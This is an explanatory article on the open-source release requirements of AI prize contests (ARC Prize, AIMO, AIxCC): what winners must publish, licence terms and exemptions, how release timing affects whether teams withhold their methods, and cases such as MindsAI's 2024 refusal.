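# Open-source release requirements for AI prize winners

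## What a release condition is and which contests use one

A release condition is a rule that a prize contest will pay winners only if they publish their winning systems. The main artificial intelligence (AI) contests with such a rule are the ARC Prize, for programs that solve abstract puzzles; the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, for programs that solve competition mathematics; and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid teams for programs that find and repair software flaws. Smaller contests have had the rule too, including the LLM Efficiency Challenge, which gave entrants less than 24 hours on a single graphics card to adapt a language model and required winners to publish their models and all the code and data used to produce them.

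Under this rule, the entrant gives up secrecy in exchange for what the organiser offers, which is money, publicity and usually something hard to get elsewhere, such as a score on hidden problems or free computing time. Anyone may use ARC Prize's public puzzles and leaderboards independently, but competing officially, with access to the private evaluations and a chance at the money, "comes with a commitment to transparency and openness". A university group that would have published anyway gives up almost nothing, while a company that hopes to sell its system may be giving up more than the prize is worth.

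### The parts of a published system

An AI system has several parts, and a team can publish some without the others. The code includes the software that trains the model and the software that runs it. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further. The training data are the examples the model learned from. The written account is a paper or report in which the team explains what it did. Most contestants build on a base model, which someone else has already trained, instead of training a large model from scratch.

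An entry to the 2026 ARC Prize shows how many pieces can be involved. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available base model with 176 billion weights, which was too large for the contest's hardware. To shrink it, Frieder removed some of its internal sub-networks, stored the rest at three bits per number, and trained the reduced model to imitate the original. The system also needed a modified version of the software that serves the model, a second, smaller model that drafts text to speed up the first, and an agent program in which copies of the model write and test candidate solutions. One submission in each of the two puzzle tracks used weights trained further by trial and error. Frieder concludes that the performance came from many such choices together, not from any single component.

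Someone with only the code for a system like this would have a program that calls a model they do not have. The weights alone would be of limited use without the modified serving software, at least on the contest's hardware and within its time limit. Someone with only the paper would have to repeat the training, which costs money and would not yield the same numbers.

Other entries are much simpler to hand over. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an AIMO entry that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a base model whose weights were already public, with no extra training. The program attempts each problem eight times and takes a weighted vote on the answer. Almost all of the entry's contribution is its code, but even a perfect copy would not reliably reproduce a given result. Over 21 runs of the unchanged system, the best and worst scores differed by eight problems on a 50-problem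 test. The attempts involve random choices, and Nitarach attributes part of the spread to noise from shared hardware.

AIxCC raises another difficulty because its teams could use commercial language models over the internet. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest that draws on all seven finalists' code, reports that each team in the final had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for these models. A team can publish all the code it wrote but has no right to release the commercial models' weights. Anyone who reruns the code has to pay for access, and may find that the model the code was tuned for has since changed.

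A team can release nearly everything. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a mathematics system built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. The accompanying release includes two sets of trained weights, the training data, the code for training and running the system, and the solutions it submitted. The report also gives the computing hours and the amount of text generated in the competition run, so readers can judge whether they could afford a rerun.

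### The three main contests

The ARC Prize Foundation has run the **ARC Prize** every year since 2024. Its problems come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet devised to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems rather than recall. A classic puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which joined the contest in 2026, consists of what ARC Prize calls video-game-like environments, where the player must discover the goal as well as the rules. The first contest was backed by $1 million, and ARC Prize (2024) described it as an experiment to test whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, needs new ideas. The 2026 edition offered $2 million across two puzzle tracks and a prize for papers.

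Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, hosts the ARC contests. Entrants submit programs, which Kaggle runs without internet access, and scores on a private evaluation set (hidden test problems) decide the winners. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the results of December 4, 2026 ended the format that began in 2024. The organisers paid out nearly $1 million of the 2026 prize money and plan a successor test for early 2027.

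The trading firm XTX Markets launched the **AIMO Prize** on 27 November 2023, according to AIMO Prize's *Updates*. Half of the $10 million fund is a grand prize for the first AI model to reach the gold medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in a contest that the organisers approve. The IMO is the yearly competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Smaller progress prizes lead up to the grand prize. The first opened on Kaggle in April 2024 with a pool of $1.048 million. Its problems were below olympiad difficulty, according to AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*. By the third, in 2026, the problems had reached olympiad level, with whole-number answers between 0 and 99,999 that a computer can mark, according to *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* by the contestant Nakago (2026). The prize money that year was $2.2 million, according to the Fields Model Initiative's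 *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a side contest for researchers who study the AIMO entries.

Ranking in AIMO works much as it does in ARC. *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025), which reports on an entry to the second contest, describes two hidden sets of 50 problems. Teams could see their scores on one set during the contest, and the other set determined the final result. In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a further contest in which expert graders mark full proofs and entrants may use only base models from three "fully open" families. The makers of such models publish the training data and training code as well as the weights, so the organisers have in effect extended the openness requirement from the contestant's own work to the base model it builds on.

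**AIxCC** ran from August 2023 to August 2025. DARPA organised it with ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health, and held the semifinal and final at the security conference DEF CON. Each team built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds and repairs software flaws without human help. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set out $29.5 million in planned prizes: up to $7 million for small businesses at the start, $2 million for each of up to seven semifinal winners, and $8.5 million for the top three in the final. In December 2023, DARPA had raised the number of semifinal prizes from five to seven, which added $4 million to the total, according to its *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023).

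The hidden test in AIxCC used real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers made most of the flaws by hand so that they could not have been in language models' training data. Teams earned more points for a working repair than for demonstrating that a flaw existed, and more for submitting quickly. Before the scored final, the seven finalists had three unscored practice rounds on separate problems.

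AIxCC added its release condition after launch. At the launch, Maddison reported in *The US government is launching a competition to find the best AI* that the organisers would ask winners to open their systems but that doing so was "purely voluntary". According to the rules' change log, DARPA revised its open-source requirements twice before the end of 2023. By the semifinal, DARPA (2024) stated that teams had to agree to an open-source release to accept prizes and compete in the final.

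### Why the sponsors want publication

ARC Prize gives the most ambitious reason. Its primary mission is to speed up progress toward "open" AGI by making the best solutions freely available to all researchers. An earlier version of its announcement for 2026 ties this to a hope that AGI will benefit all of humanity. The foundation also wants more researchers to try new ideas. Publication fits that aim fairly directly, because other researchers can't build on a new idea that stays inside one company.

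According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, the fund exists to encourage open development of models that reason mathematically, "leading to the creation of a publicly shared AI model" that can win an IMO gold medal. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* recounts, but neither company published the weights. Public sharing has become a more important part of the goal since the launch, because a contest that sought only proof that a machine could win gold would have had little left to pay for.

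DARPA justified the requirement as a way to get the technology to people who work on security and software sooner. The White House's launch announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), gave the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, the job of helping to get the winning code "put to use right away". Nextgov's *DARPA prepares to assess top teams in DEF CON AI-cyber competition* (2025) reports that Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, told reporters the goal was to help the owners of critical infrastructure without forcing extra expense on them. When the final ended, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, described the release in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) as a way to get the systems to defenders immediately.

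### What a release condition can be for

These reasons run together some purposes that are worth keeping apart, since a release can serve one of them well and another badly.

The first reason for requiring release is to let others check the result. The LLM Efficiency Challenge cites fair evaluation and reproducible results as reasons for its rules. For ARC and AIMO the argument is weaker than it looks, because Kaggle has already run the winning program on the hidden problems and the organisers know the score before publication. Publication lets outsiders see how the program got that score, and in particular whether it solves problems in a general way or exploits some quirk of the test. They still cannot rerun the ranking while the problems stay hidden. *RIMO* (2025), a paper that introduces a rival mathematics benchmark, makes this complaint about AIMO, saying that its format limits long-term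 reproducibility for research that compares systems.

Researchers may also be able to check a system that has not been released to the public. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, participants study models entered in AIMO and try to tell those that answer a problem robustly from those that rely on a spurious pattern. Researchers can submit a one-page proposal to apply for computing time and ready-to-run copies of the best systems. These systems get closer scrutiny than most published code, even though the organisers decide who receives the copies.

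A release condition can also supply what economists call a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which private firms therefore tend to underproduce. The prize covers some of the cost of developing the winning entry, and anyone may then use it. This is DARPA's main argument for requiring release and a large part of AIMO's. The intended beneficiaries are people who never entered the contest, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library or a hospital's technical staff. They need a program that runs on their own machines at a price they can afford, and somebody to maintain it. They have little interest in how the team trained its model. A CRS that depends on paid access to commercial models is only partly free for these users.

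The remaining purpose is to let next year's entrants start from this year's best work. The Fields Model Initiative describes turning the engineering effort in AIMO into "stepping stones" for future years, and notes that AIMO now makes detailed training reports a condition of participation. The written account and the training data may be more useful for this purpose than the finished program, since competitors want to know what to change. The relevant evidence is reuse, meaning later work that runs, adapts or retrains the released code, weights or data, rather than citations in papers.

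A release helps entrants in a contest's next round only if it arrives before they have settled on an approach. In 2026, ARC Prize tried to shorten the wait by offering two milestone prizes for the best open-source solutions partway through the ARC-AGI-3 contest, so that rivals could build on them the same year. AIxCC had no next round, and its nearest predecessor, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in 2016. Any reuse of the AIxCC systems would therefore have to come mostly from people outside any contest.

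## What winners must hand over

All three contests require winners to publish, but what the public receives differs greatly between them. It depends partly on the wording of the release condition and partly on what the organisers let a program rely on during scoring. The table compares the ARC Prize's 2026 rules, the terms AIMO has announced since 2024, and version 5 of the AIxCC rules, dated 29 March 2024.

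| Contest | What the winner publishes | Licence | What is exempt | Third-party parts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2026 | The entrant's own code and methods, in reproducible form | Public-domain-style, such as CC0 or MIT-0 | Nothing listed | Anything under an open-source licence that allows public sharing; no internet during scoring |
| AIMO | Code, methodology, data and model parameters | "Open publication", with no licence named | Nothing listed | Downloadable base models; in the June 2026 contest, only three fully open families |
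| AIxCC | All source code and artifacts made for the entry, including models | Any OSI-approved licence | Work older than the kickoff; external commercial products | Commercial products, including closed models reached over the internet |

### ARC Prize

ARC Prize requires entrants to release their own code and methods under a public-domain-style licence, such as CC0 or MIT-0. Under CC0, an author gives up copyright as far as the law allows, while MIT-0 lets anyone copy, change or sell the work without crediting the author. Third-party code can keep its existing licence if that licence is open source and permits public sharing. The rules give Apache-2.0 and GPLv3 as examples. ARC Prize used the same wording in 2025.

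Unlike CC0, GPLv3 requires anyone who distributes a program containing GPLv3 code to offer the source of the whole program on the same terms. An ARC winner who builds on GPLv3 code can still put their own files under CC0, and others can use those files however they like. But anyone who distributes the complete system must also comply with GPLv3.

The suggested licences cover "methods" less fully than code. Copyright protects a program's text but not the idea behind it, and CC0 does not affect patent rights. In theory, an entrant could therefore release the code and keep a patent on the technique. ARC Prize could then refuse to pay, since it awards prizes at its sole discretion after a review by its technical team.

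The licence clause doesn't mention weights or training data. This hardly matters for weights, because Kaggle runs submissions without internet access. A program can't send requests to GPT or Claude on their makers' computers, so the submission has to include any model it uses. ARC Prize also requires winning submissions to be reproducible, and a program that needs specially trained weights can't be reproduced without them. The omission matters more for training data. A winner could publish a program and weights that reproduce the score without publishing the examples used in training. It's debatable whether those examples count as part of the "methods".

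ARC Prize mostly pays separately for full written explanations. In 2025 it set aside $75,000 for papers and $50,000 for top scores, and each paper had to describe a submission to the contest.

ARC Prize clearly expects entrants to build on other people's models, since its official template for 2026 was based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In one milestone entry that ARC Prize describes, an entrant called Reki kept the template but replaced the model with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Reki contributed the software around the model, including a running memory of past moves and fixed rules for where to click.

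### AIMO

AIMO named its release condition before explaining it. AIMO Prize proposed, as one of its design principles, that winners must have followed its "public sharing protocol" by the time of the award. In an online discussion on launch day (Renshaw, Topaz and Rute, 2023), Rute welcomed the contest but cited the protocol's meaning as one of the details still missing.

In April 2024, XTX Markets (2024), the sponsor, announced that teams in the first progress prize contest would have to openly publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters (weights) to receive prizes. AIMO Prize repeats the list on its page for that contest.

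This is the only one of the three conditions that lists the training data and the explanation as well as the program, and it has no exemption for older work. But it doesn't specify a licence. Copyright applies by default, so a team could publish its files on a website without giving anyone clear permission to reuse them. Numina, the French non-profit that won $131,000 in the first contest, went further and has since open-sourced its models and datasets, according to XTX Markets.

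How useful the four items are depends on how the winner built the system. NemoSkills, a team that included Nvidia researchers, won the second contest in 2025. It started from Qwen2.5-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the team's own examples. Nitarach puts the training set at 540,000 problems. Releasing the data and weights for an entry like this would save other researchers a great deal of work. The team also used parts from elsewhere, including ReDrafter, a technique developed at Apple that produced one of the larger speed gains, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*.

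Nitarach's own entry to the third contest, in 2026, is at the other extreme. It used an unmodified public model, so it had no new weights or training data to publish. The code that runs the model was based on another contestant's pipeline. If this entry had won, the release condition would have added a modest amount of code and a written account to what was already available. The account might well have been more useful than the code, since most of it describes failed experiments.

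One well-equipped laboratory can also run an AIMO system. Nitarach's entry used no external APIs and ran on a single H100 graphics card, with five hours for all 50 problems. The model's weights filled about 75 of the card's 80 gigabytes of memory. The ARC Prize has worked at a similar scale, valuing the computing available to a 2025 entry at about $50.

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge offers some evidence that these systems are complete. Its organisers, Štefánik and colleagues, plan to have researchers examine the internal workings of at least eight top-performing models, which outsiders couldn't do if the models were available only through an API. They note that one of the three highest-ranked models in the third AIMO contest was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download.

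By keeping closed models out, AIMO has paid for a weaker system than was commercially available. Nitarach cites a March 2025 evaluation by OpenAI and AIMO in which commercial models, given enough computing, solved all 50 problems from the second contest, while the best Kaggle entry solved 34. Excluding closed models is reasonable if the aim is a shared model, but hard to defend if the aim is the highest score.

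AIMO went further in the same direction with its June 2026 contest for fully open base models, for which AIMO Prize (2026) allows only the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families. The rule mainly limits what contestants may use, and winners would publish their own work much as before. The public gains a system that researchers can in principle trace back to the base model's training data. But the rule excludes the Qwen and gpt-oss models that earlier entries relied on, so scores may well be lower, at least at first.

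### AIxCC

AIxCC's release requirement covers only new work. Section 3.4 of the rules DARPA issued in March 2024 applies it to all source code and artifacts, explicitly including models, that a team generated for its CRS and used in its entry. Finalists had to publish both the system they entered in the semifinal and the one they entered in the final.

A team could choose any OSI-approved licence. These range from MIT, which asks for little more than a credit, to GPLv3. The choice has commercial consequences. A security company that releases its CRS under GPLv3 lets every defender run it, while making it awkward for a rival to build the code into a closed product. A company that used MIT-0, as the ARC Prize suggests, would have no such protection. (MIT-0 would satisfy DARPA as well. CC0 would not, because the Open Source Initiative hasn't approved it.)

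Section 3.4 exempts intellectual property that existed before the kickoff, and external commercial products on which the CRS relies. DARPA announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023, but the rules define the kickoff as the release of the competition documents in March 2024. On a plain reading, a team could have spent more than seven months writing tools with the contest in mind and then treated them as pre-existing.

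DARPA also set no limit on how much of a system could be exempt, relying instead on disclosure. Small businesses that applied for the early $1 million prizes had to name the licence they would use, list the parts they expected to be exempt, and describe the risks in their plan. This open-source strategy made up a tenth of the score for their papers. The release requirement applied only to teams that got past the semifinal, so winners of the early prizes could keep that money without releasing anything. Every finalist had to give DARPA a detailed release plan.

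The argument for exempting older work is that experienced companies might not have entered otherwise. A firm that has spent ten years on a program analyser would be risking its main product for a chance at a few million dollars. But the new code may be of little use without the older tool. Some of the technology in the final did have a long history. Zhang and colleagues cite papers from 2013 and 2016 for the way the finalist Lacrosse coordinated its search for flaws, and members of the team helped write those papers. Lacrosse may have published all the code involved, but the rules would have let it withhold anything that old.

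DARPA was entitled to more than the public was. Finalists had to give the agency all source code and artifacts needed to build and run their systems. The exemptions in section 3.4 apply only to the open-source release, so DARPA could receive an old proprietary tool without it becoming public. Teams also had to submit a technical report on their system's design to DARPA, but the rules don't require them to publish it.

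DARPA revised this wording in version 3, on 26 October 2023, and again in version 4, on 13 December, when it revised every section. It changed section 3.4 once more in version 5. The change log gives only the topic of each change, so it doesn't show when DARPA added the exemptions or whether they were once narrower. Maddison reported at the launch that release was voluntary, so it most likely became compulsory in the October or December revision.

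### How much of an AIxCC system was closed

DARPA would have struggled to run the contest without the exemption for commercial products. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were partners, and the contest was meant partly to show what teams could do with those companies' best models.

The finalists used commercial language models heavily. Zhang and colleagues report that about 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI. Their team-by-team figures add up to roughly $79,000, of which Anthropic received about $55,000 and OpenAI about $20,000. Team Atlanta, which won, spent $29,400. Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, spent $21,100, nearly all of it on Anthropic's models.

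Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only Team Atlanta used its model in the final. It had trained a version of Meta's Llama to pick out the code that its repair programs needed. DARPA had specifically included models in the release condition, but this had little effect because so few teams trained their own.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the teams' choice to the cost and uncertainty of fine-tuning and the difficulty of getting data for it. Writing good prompts for a strong commercial model was less risky. The exemption may have slightly encouraged the same choice, because a team that trained its own model had to release it, while a team that used a commercial model did not have to publish any model. But the practical reasons seem enough to explain the choice without the exemption.

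The 94% figure is a share of the finalists' spending on commercial models, not the share of each system that stayed closed. Commercial models made up only about 22% of what the finalists spent. The rest went on cloud computing, which presumably includes the cost of running Team Atlanta's Llama.

A comparison with fuzzing gives a better idea of what the closed models contributed. Fuzzing is the standard technique of feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing under laboratory conditions and found that it could expose 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for much of the difference, so without those models the systems would lose a good part of what was new about them.

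The software around the models was valuable too. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in final scores to stability, or whether a system kept working for about 143 hours without human help. Stability depends largely on code the teams wrote and had to release. Five of the seven systems sent their requests through LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets software switch between model providers. Someone who downloads one of these systems can connect it to a different model, though prompts written for one model may work less well with another.

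ARC and AIMO winners handed over a whole system that others could run, while AIxCC winners mostly handed over the software around somebody else's closed models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest add a separate track for open models. That would let the organisers measure how much performance a fully publishable system loses, without forcing every team to accept the loss.

### One system under each set of rules

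Suppose a team's system has four parts: new code that runs everything, an open model the team has fine-tuned, a program analyser the team wrote for its own use five years before the contest, and a closed commercial model it pays to use through an API. Suppose too that the team could enter the same design in any of the contests, with a different task in each.

Winners must publish their new code under every prize covered here. In the ARC Prize, anyone can use that code without conditions, while AIxCC teams could choose GPLv3 and keep some control over how competitors distribute it.

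The fine-tuned model needs more care, because the team can't loosen the terms on weights that someone else released. For the ARC Prize, the base model's licence must allow public sharing. The team may be able to store its changes in a separate add-on file, put that file under CC0, and tell users where to get the base model. Under AIMO's list, the team would have to release both the weights and the training examples. The model would be ineligible for the June 2026 contest unless it came from one of the three permitted families. In AIxCC, the team has to release the fine-tuned weights, since they are a model made for the contest. It is less clear whether the team must also release the training examples. DARPA's open-ended list of artifacts might include them, but section 3.4 doesn't mention data.

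The contests differ most over the analyser. The ARC Prize and AIMO would require the team to publish it or take it out, however old it is. The ARC Prize would still require an open-source licence if the team had bought it from another company. AIxCC would let the team use the analyser and keep it private. If the team had improved it after the kickoff, only the improvements would appear to fall under the release condition. The rules give no method for separating them from the original, and improvements to an unpublished program are of little use to anyone else.

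The paid model could not run in the ARC Prize or AIMO. The team would have to replace it with a downloadable one and would probably get a lower score. The team could still use the paid model before the contest, for instance to write training examples, if the provider's terms allowed this. AIMO would then require the team to publish those examples, so some of the closed model's output would become public. AIxCC would allow the paid model, and the team would publish the prompts and the code that calls it.

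The public would receive a system that runs as delivered from the ARC Prize or AIMO, though the team would have had to change its design to enter. It would receive most of the original design from AIxCC, without the analyser and the commercial model. Anyone with the money can buy access to a commercial model, but the analyser may be harder to replace because the team has no obligation to sell it.

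## When release falls due and what follows a refusal

A team that dislikes a release condition can stay out of the contest, or it can enter, see how well it does, and decline to publish at the end. Whether the second option is a good plan depends on when release falls due. A team has a fair idea of what its method is worth if it learns its final score before it has to publish, and is partly guessing otherwise.

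AIMO winners have until the award to follow its sharing protocol, and this deadline does not prevent a team from learning its place before deciding whether to comply. A team that refuses loses the prize, which for Numina in 2024 would have meant giving up $131,000.

The ARC Prize worked much the same way in its first year. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), entries closed on 10 November, teams had until 24 November to publish, and the organisers would name the winners on 6 December. Only teams that published could win money or appear on the final leaderboard. The live standings that year showed scores on the private evaluation set, so the leading teams knew how they had done before they had to publish.

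### The MindsAI refusal

MindsAI had the highest score of the 2024 contest, 55.5% on the private evaluation set, but was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its solution. First place went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% and did publish. The public therefore still got a solution that scored only two points lower. If the ARChitects had also refused, the best published entry would have scored 40%.

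MindsAI refused, but its reasons are less clear. Its score was far below the 85% needed for the Grand Prize, so it gave up a much smaller award for the top score. First place paid $25,000 under the 2025 rules, and the 2024 award was probably similar.

The team may have had a product in mind or research to finish, but the contest also gave it a reason to wait. ARC Prize had already committed to a 2025 contest, and the Grand Prize, then worth $600,000, was still unclaimed. Publishing would have given every rival the same starting point for the next attempt. Secrecy was worth more than $25,000 if it raised the team's chance of winning the next Grand Prize by a little over four percentage points. A large prize that rolls over from year to year can therefore discourage teams from releasing their work to collect a smaller one.

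### What a team weighs

One can write the team's choice as an inequality. Publishing is the better option if

P + R > V

where P is the prize money, R is the extra reputation that the team gains by publishing, and V is what it loses by no longer having the method to itself. R covers only the extra reputation because a team that refuses may keep some credit anyway. People still know that MindsAI scored 55.5%. V is usually less than the method's full value, since a company can sell services based on code that it has published.

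All three amounts depend on how good the method turns out to be. The prize schedule caps P but not V, so teams are most likely to withhold their best methods. Suppose a team thinks it has a one in five chance of a strong result. In the example below, the prizes are the 2025 sums for first and fifth place, and the other figures are invented.

| | Strong result (1 in 5) | Weak result (4 in 5) |
|---|---|---|
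| Prize (P) | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Reputation from publishing (R) | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Value of keeping the method private (V) | $60,000 | $2,000 |

If the team learns its score first, it can base its choice on the result. After a strong result it keeps the method, because $60,000 is more than $40,000. After a weak result it publishes and gains $10,000, so the organisers receive the method only when it isn't very good. On average this policy is worth $20,000 to the team (a fifth of $60,000 plus four fifths of $10,000).

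Now suppose the team must decide whether to publish before it sees the score, so it has to make the same choice in both cases. Suppose also that it could still use a method whose score it never learned. Publishing is worth $16,000 on average and withholding $13,600, so the team publishes, and the organisers get the strong method if there is one. The team has lost the option of waiting to see whether the method is worth hiding, which was worth $4,000 to it, the difference between $20,000 and $16,000.

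The result depends on V. If a strong method were worth $200,000 in private hands, the team would make $41,600 on average by withholding and still only $16,000 by publishing. It would publish nothing, and the organisers would lose even the weak method they would have received under the old order. With the other numbers unchanged, withholding becomes the better choice for the team when V is above $72,000. Asking for release first therefore helps with methods of moderate private value but can backfire with very valuable ones.

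### Release before the final score

In 2025, ARC Prize changed its rules so that entrants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores, a change it listed under "stronger open source provisions". *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced that year's puzzles, describes two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The public leaderboard showed a team's score on the semi-private set after every submission, but its score on the private set stayed hidden until the team had published its solution.

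Teams therefore had some indication of their likely final scores when they decided whether to release their code. In a table of 2025 high scores from ARC Prize, the ARChitects had 16.94%, MindsAI 15.42% and the independent entrant Guillermo Barbadillo 11.94%. The table seems to predate the end of the contest, since it doesn't include the eventual winner, NVARC. Their final private scores, published with the results, were 16.53%, 12.64% and 6.53% (ARC Prize, 2025). Different versions of the programs may explain some of the differences. Even so, the ARChitects could have predicted their final score closely from the earlier one, while Barbadillo's final score was nearly half below his earlier one.

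The team in the example above would gain by publishing only if it put its chance of a strong result below about 29%. If a good semi-private score raised its estimate from 20% to 80%, publishing would be worth $34,000 and withholding $48,400, so the team would go back to hiding its best work. Concealing the last score has the most effect on teams that are quite unsure how they will do, and the leaders are probably the surest.

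The new order may also give teams a reputational reason to publish. In 2024, MindsAI's score on the private set was visible whether or not the team published. From 2025, a team that refused would have only a semi-private score to show investors or employers, not an official private one. That raises R, since the team now has to publish to get full credit.

Giotto.ai led the earlier table with 27.08%, but neither the team nor that score appears in the final results. This is not good evidence of another refusal, because a team can also miss the prizes if its score drops on the private set or its entry fails the organisers' technical review.

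In 2026 ARC Prize applied the publish-first rule to all three tracks, including the one for papers. Entrants for the paper track's Grand Prize, which went to the best written account of a solution, had to publish everything within seven days of the submission deadline. This meant publishing by 9 November, almost four weeks before the results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* states that the organisers will remove a prize-eligible participant who does not publish. A removed team loses little more money than it would have under the 2024 rule, which would also have left it without a prize. The main additional loss is its place in the contest record.

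ARC Prize also gave teams a more direct incentive to publish by raising the first prize on the ARC-AGI-2 track from $25,000 in 2025 to $75,000 in 2026. In the example, that increase alone would lead the team to publish a strong method whatever the order of events, since $90,000 is more than $60,000. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, Yi-Chia Chen, who won that track as Fields Model, received about $450,000 in all, and every winning solution was open source. It is hard to tell how much of that compliance came from the timing rule and how much from the money.

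### MindsAI after 2024

MindsAI did publish the next time. By 2025 two of its members, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, were at Tufa Labs, an AI research company in Zurich, and the team competed as "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs". It finished third with 12.64% and won $5,000. The 2025 puzzles were much harder, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 55.5%. ARC Prize links to the team's code, a paper, a further write-up and a video.

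The published system relies on test-time training, in which the program further trains its model during the contest run on the puzzles it is solving. ARC Prize describes a heavily engineered version of this, combined with voting across altered copies of each puzzle and some new techniques in the earlier training. The papers the organisers recognised that year included one by Cole and Osman on how and why deep learning works for ARC. The release gave outsiders a detailed account of the team's 2025 approach, though not necessarily of the program it had withheld the year before.

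The new timing rule may not explain the change, because other things had changed too. Cole and Osman had joined a company with its own interests, and a rival had published a solution that came within two points of their withheld one, which must have reduced the value of secrecy. Prize money doesn't explain the change either, because the team was third on the semi-private table and could expect $5,000, much less than first place would have brought. If the inequality describes the team's decision at all, R had gone up or V had come down.

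Tufa Labs had meanwhile released the code for another winning program, StochasticGoose. It won the short preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 that the ARC Prize Foundation ran in the summer of 2025. The schedule for release was unusually tight. Entrants did not have to publish when they submitted, but a winner who wanted the prize had to do so by 10 a.m. on 11 August, about ten hours after submissions closed (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* names Dries Smit as the lead developer and Cole as an adviser.

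### Paying for publication partway through

In the full ARC-AGI-3 track of 2026, which followed the preview contest, ARC Prize tried paying teams to publish while the contest was still running. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* set milestone deadlines of 30 June and 30 September. Each carried prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 for the best solutions that were open source by that date. Final submissions were due on 2 November, so rivals had about four months to study the first batch and about one month for the second.

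A leading team that accepted a milestone prize risked losing final prize money. The planned awards for the top final scores were $40,000 for first place and $15,000 for second, so a leader that published in June and then finished second to a team using its code would have lost $25,000, the same amount as the first milestone prize. That looks like a fair trade, because the leader might well have stayed ahead, and it could keep any later improvements to itself until November. But a team that believed in September it was close to the perfect score required for the $700,000 Grand Prize would have had good reason to skip the milestone.

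Tufa Labs took first place at the June milestone with a program called The Duck, and ARC Prize links to its notebook, a write-up and a video. The program uses a small open model that plays each game by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools had made the model play worse, a finding that could save a rival weeks of work. ARC Prize then told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or an existing submission.

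Faisal reports that Tufa Labs still finished first on the ARC-AGI-3 track in December, with 72.56%, and second on the ARC-AGI-2 track. Nobody claimed the Grand Prize. This is only one case, and the company may have held back its best ideas in June, but it evidently kept its lead despite publishing early.

The people involved also seem to have changed since 2024, so the company's record doesn't quite show people changing their minds. Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), an interview with the ARC-AGI-3 team, names the founder, Benjamin Crouzier, along with Jeroen Cottaar, Dries Smit, Stefano Viel and Michal Tesnar, but not Cole or Osman. The clearest link to MindsAI is Smit. Cole was an adviser on Smit's StochasticGoose, and ARC Prize's account calls the later program, The Duck, StochasticGoose's "spiritual successor".

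### AIxCC and the two-week limit

DARPA asked for a commitment much earlier than the other organisers. Under its March 2024 rules, a team that accepted a $2 million semifinal prize and a place in the final agreed to publish both its semifinal and final systems. It did not have to publish either until after the final, so finalists did not have to show rivals their code during the contest.

At that point a finalist had $2 million for certain and a chance at final prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. A finalist with no idea where it would place among the seven could expect an average of about $1.2 million from the final prizes, which makes P roughly $3.2 million. It also had to estimate V for a system a year from completion. A security company could still decide its technology was worth more than P, but it would have been turning down far more money than MindsAI did.

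Teams had two weeks after the final to publish their systems. If a team didn't, DARPA reserved the right to disqualify it or to publish the team's system itself. DARPA would have been able to publish because finalists had to give it everything needed to build and run their entries. It would first have had to separate out any older tools that the rules exempted, which may be one reason it encouraged teams to mark proprietary documents.

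Disqualification is a weak threat once the last event is over. The top three teams had final prizes to lose, but the other four did not. The rules contain no clause on repaying the $2 million, though DARPA might have argued that a team that broke its agreement had no right to keep the money. For those four, the more serious threat was that DARPA would publish anyway. MindsAI did not face that threat under the 2024 ARC Prize rules. Kaggle had run the team's program to score it, but the only stated penalty for refusing was exclusion from the prizes and the leaderboard.

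All seven AIxCC finalists' systems became public. Four were available on 8 August 2025, when DARPA announced the results at DEF CON. A fifth followed soon afterwards, and the remaining two came later. The two-week deadline was 22 August if it ran from the announcement, or 24 August if it ran from the end of the conference. The first four teams were therefore early, and the other three were not yet late on 8 August. It is less certain that the last two met the deadline.

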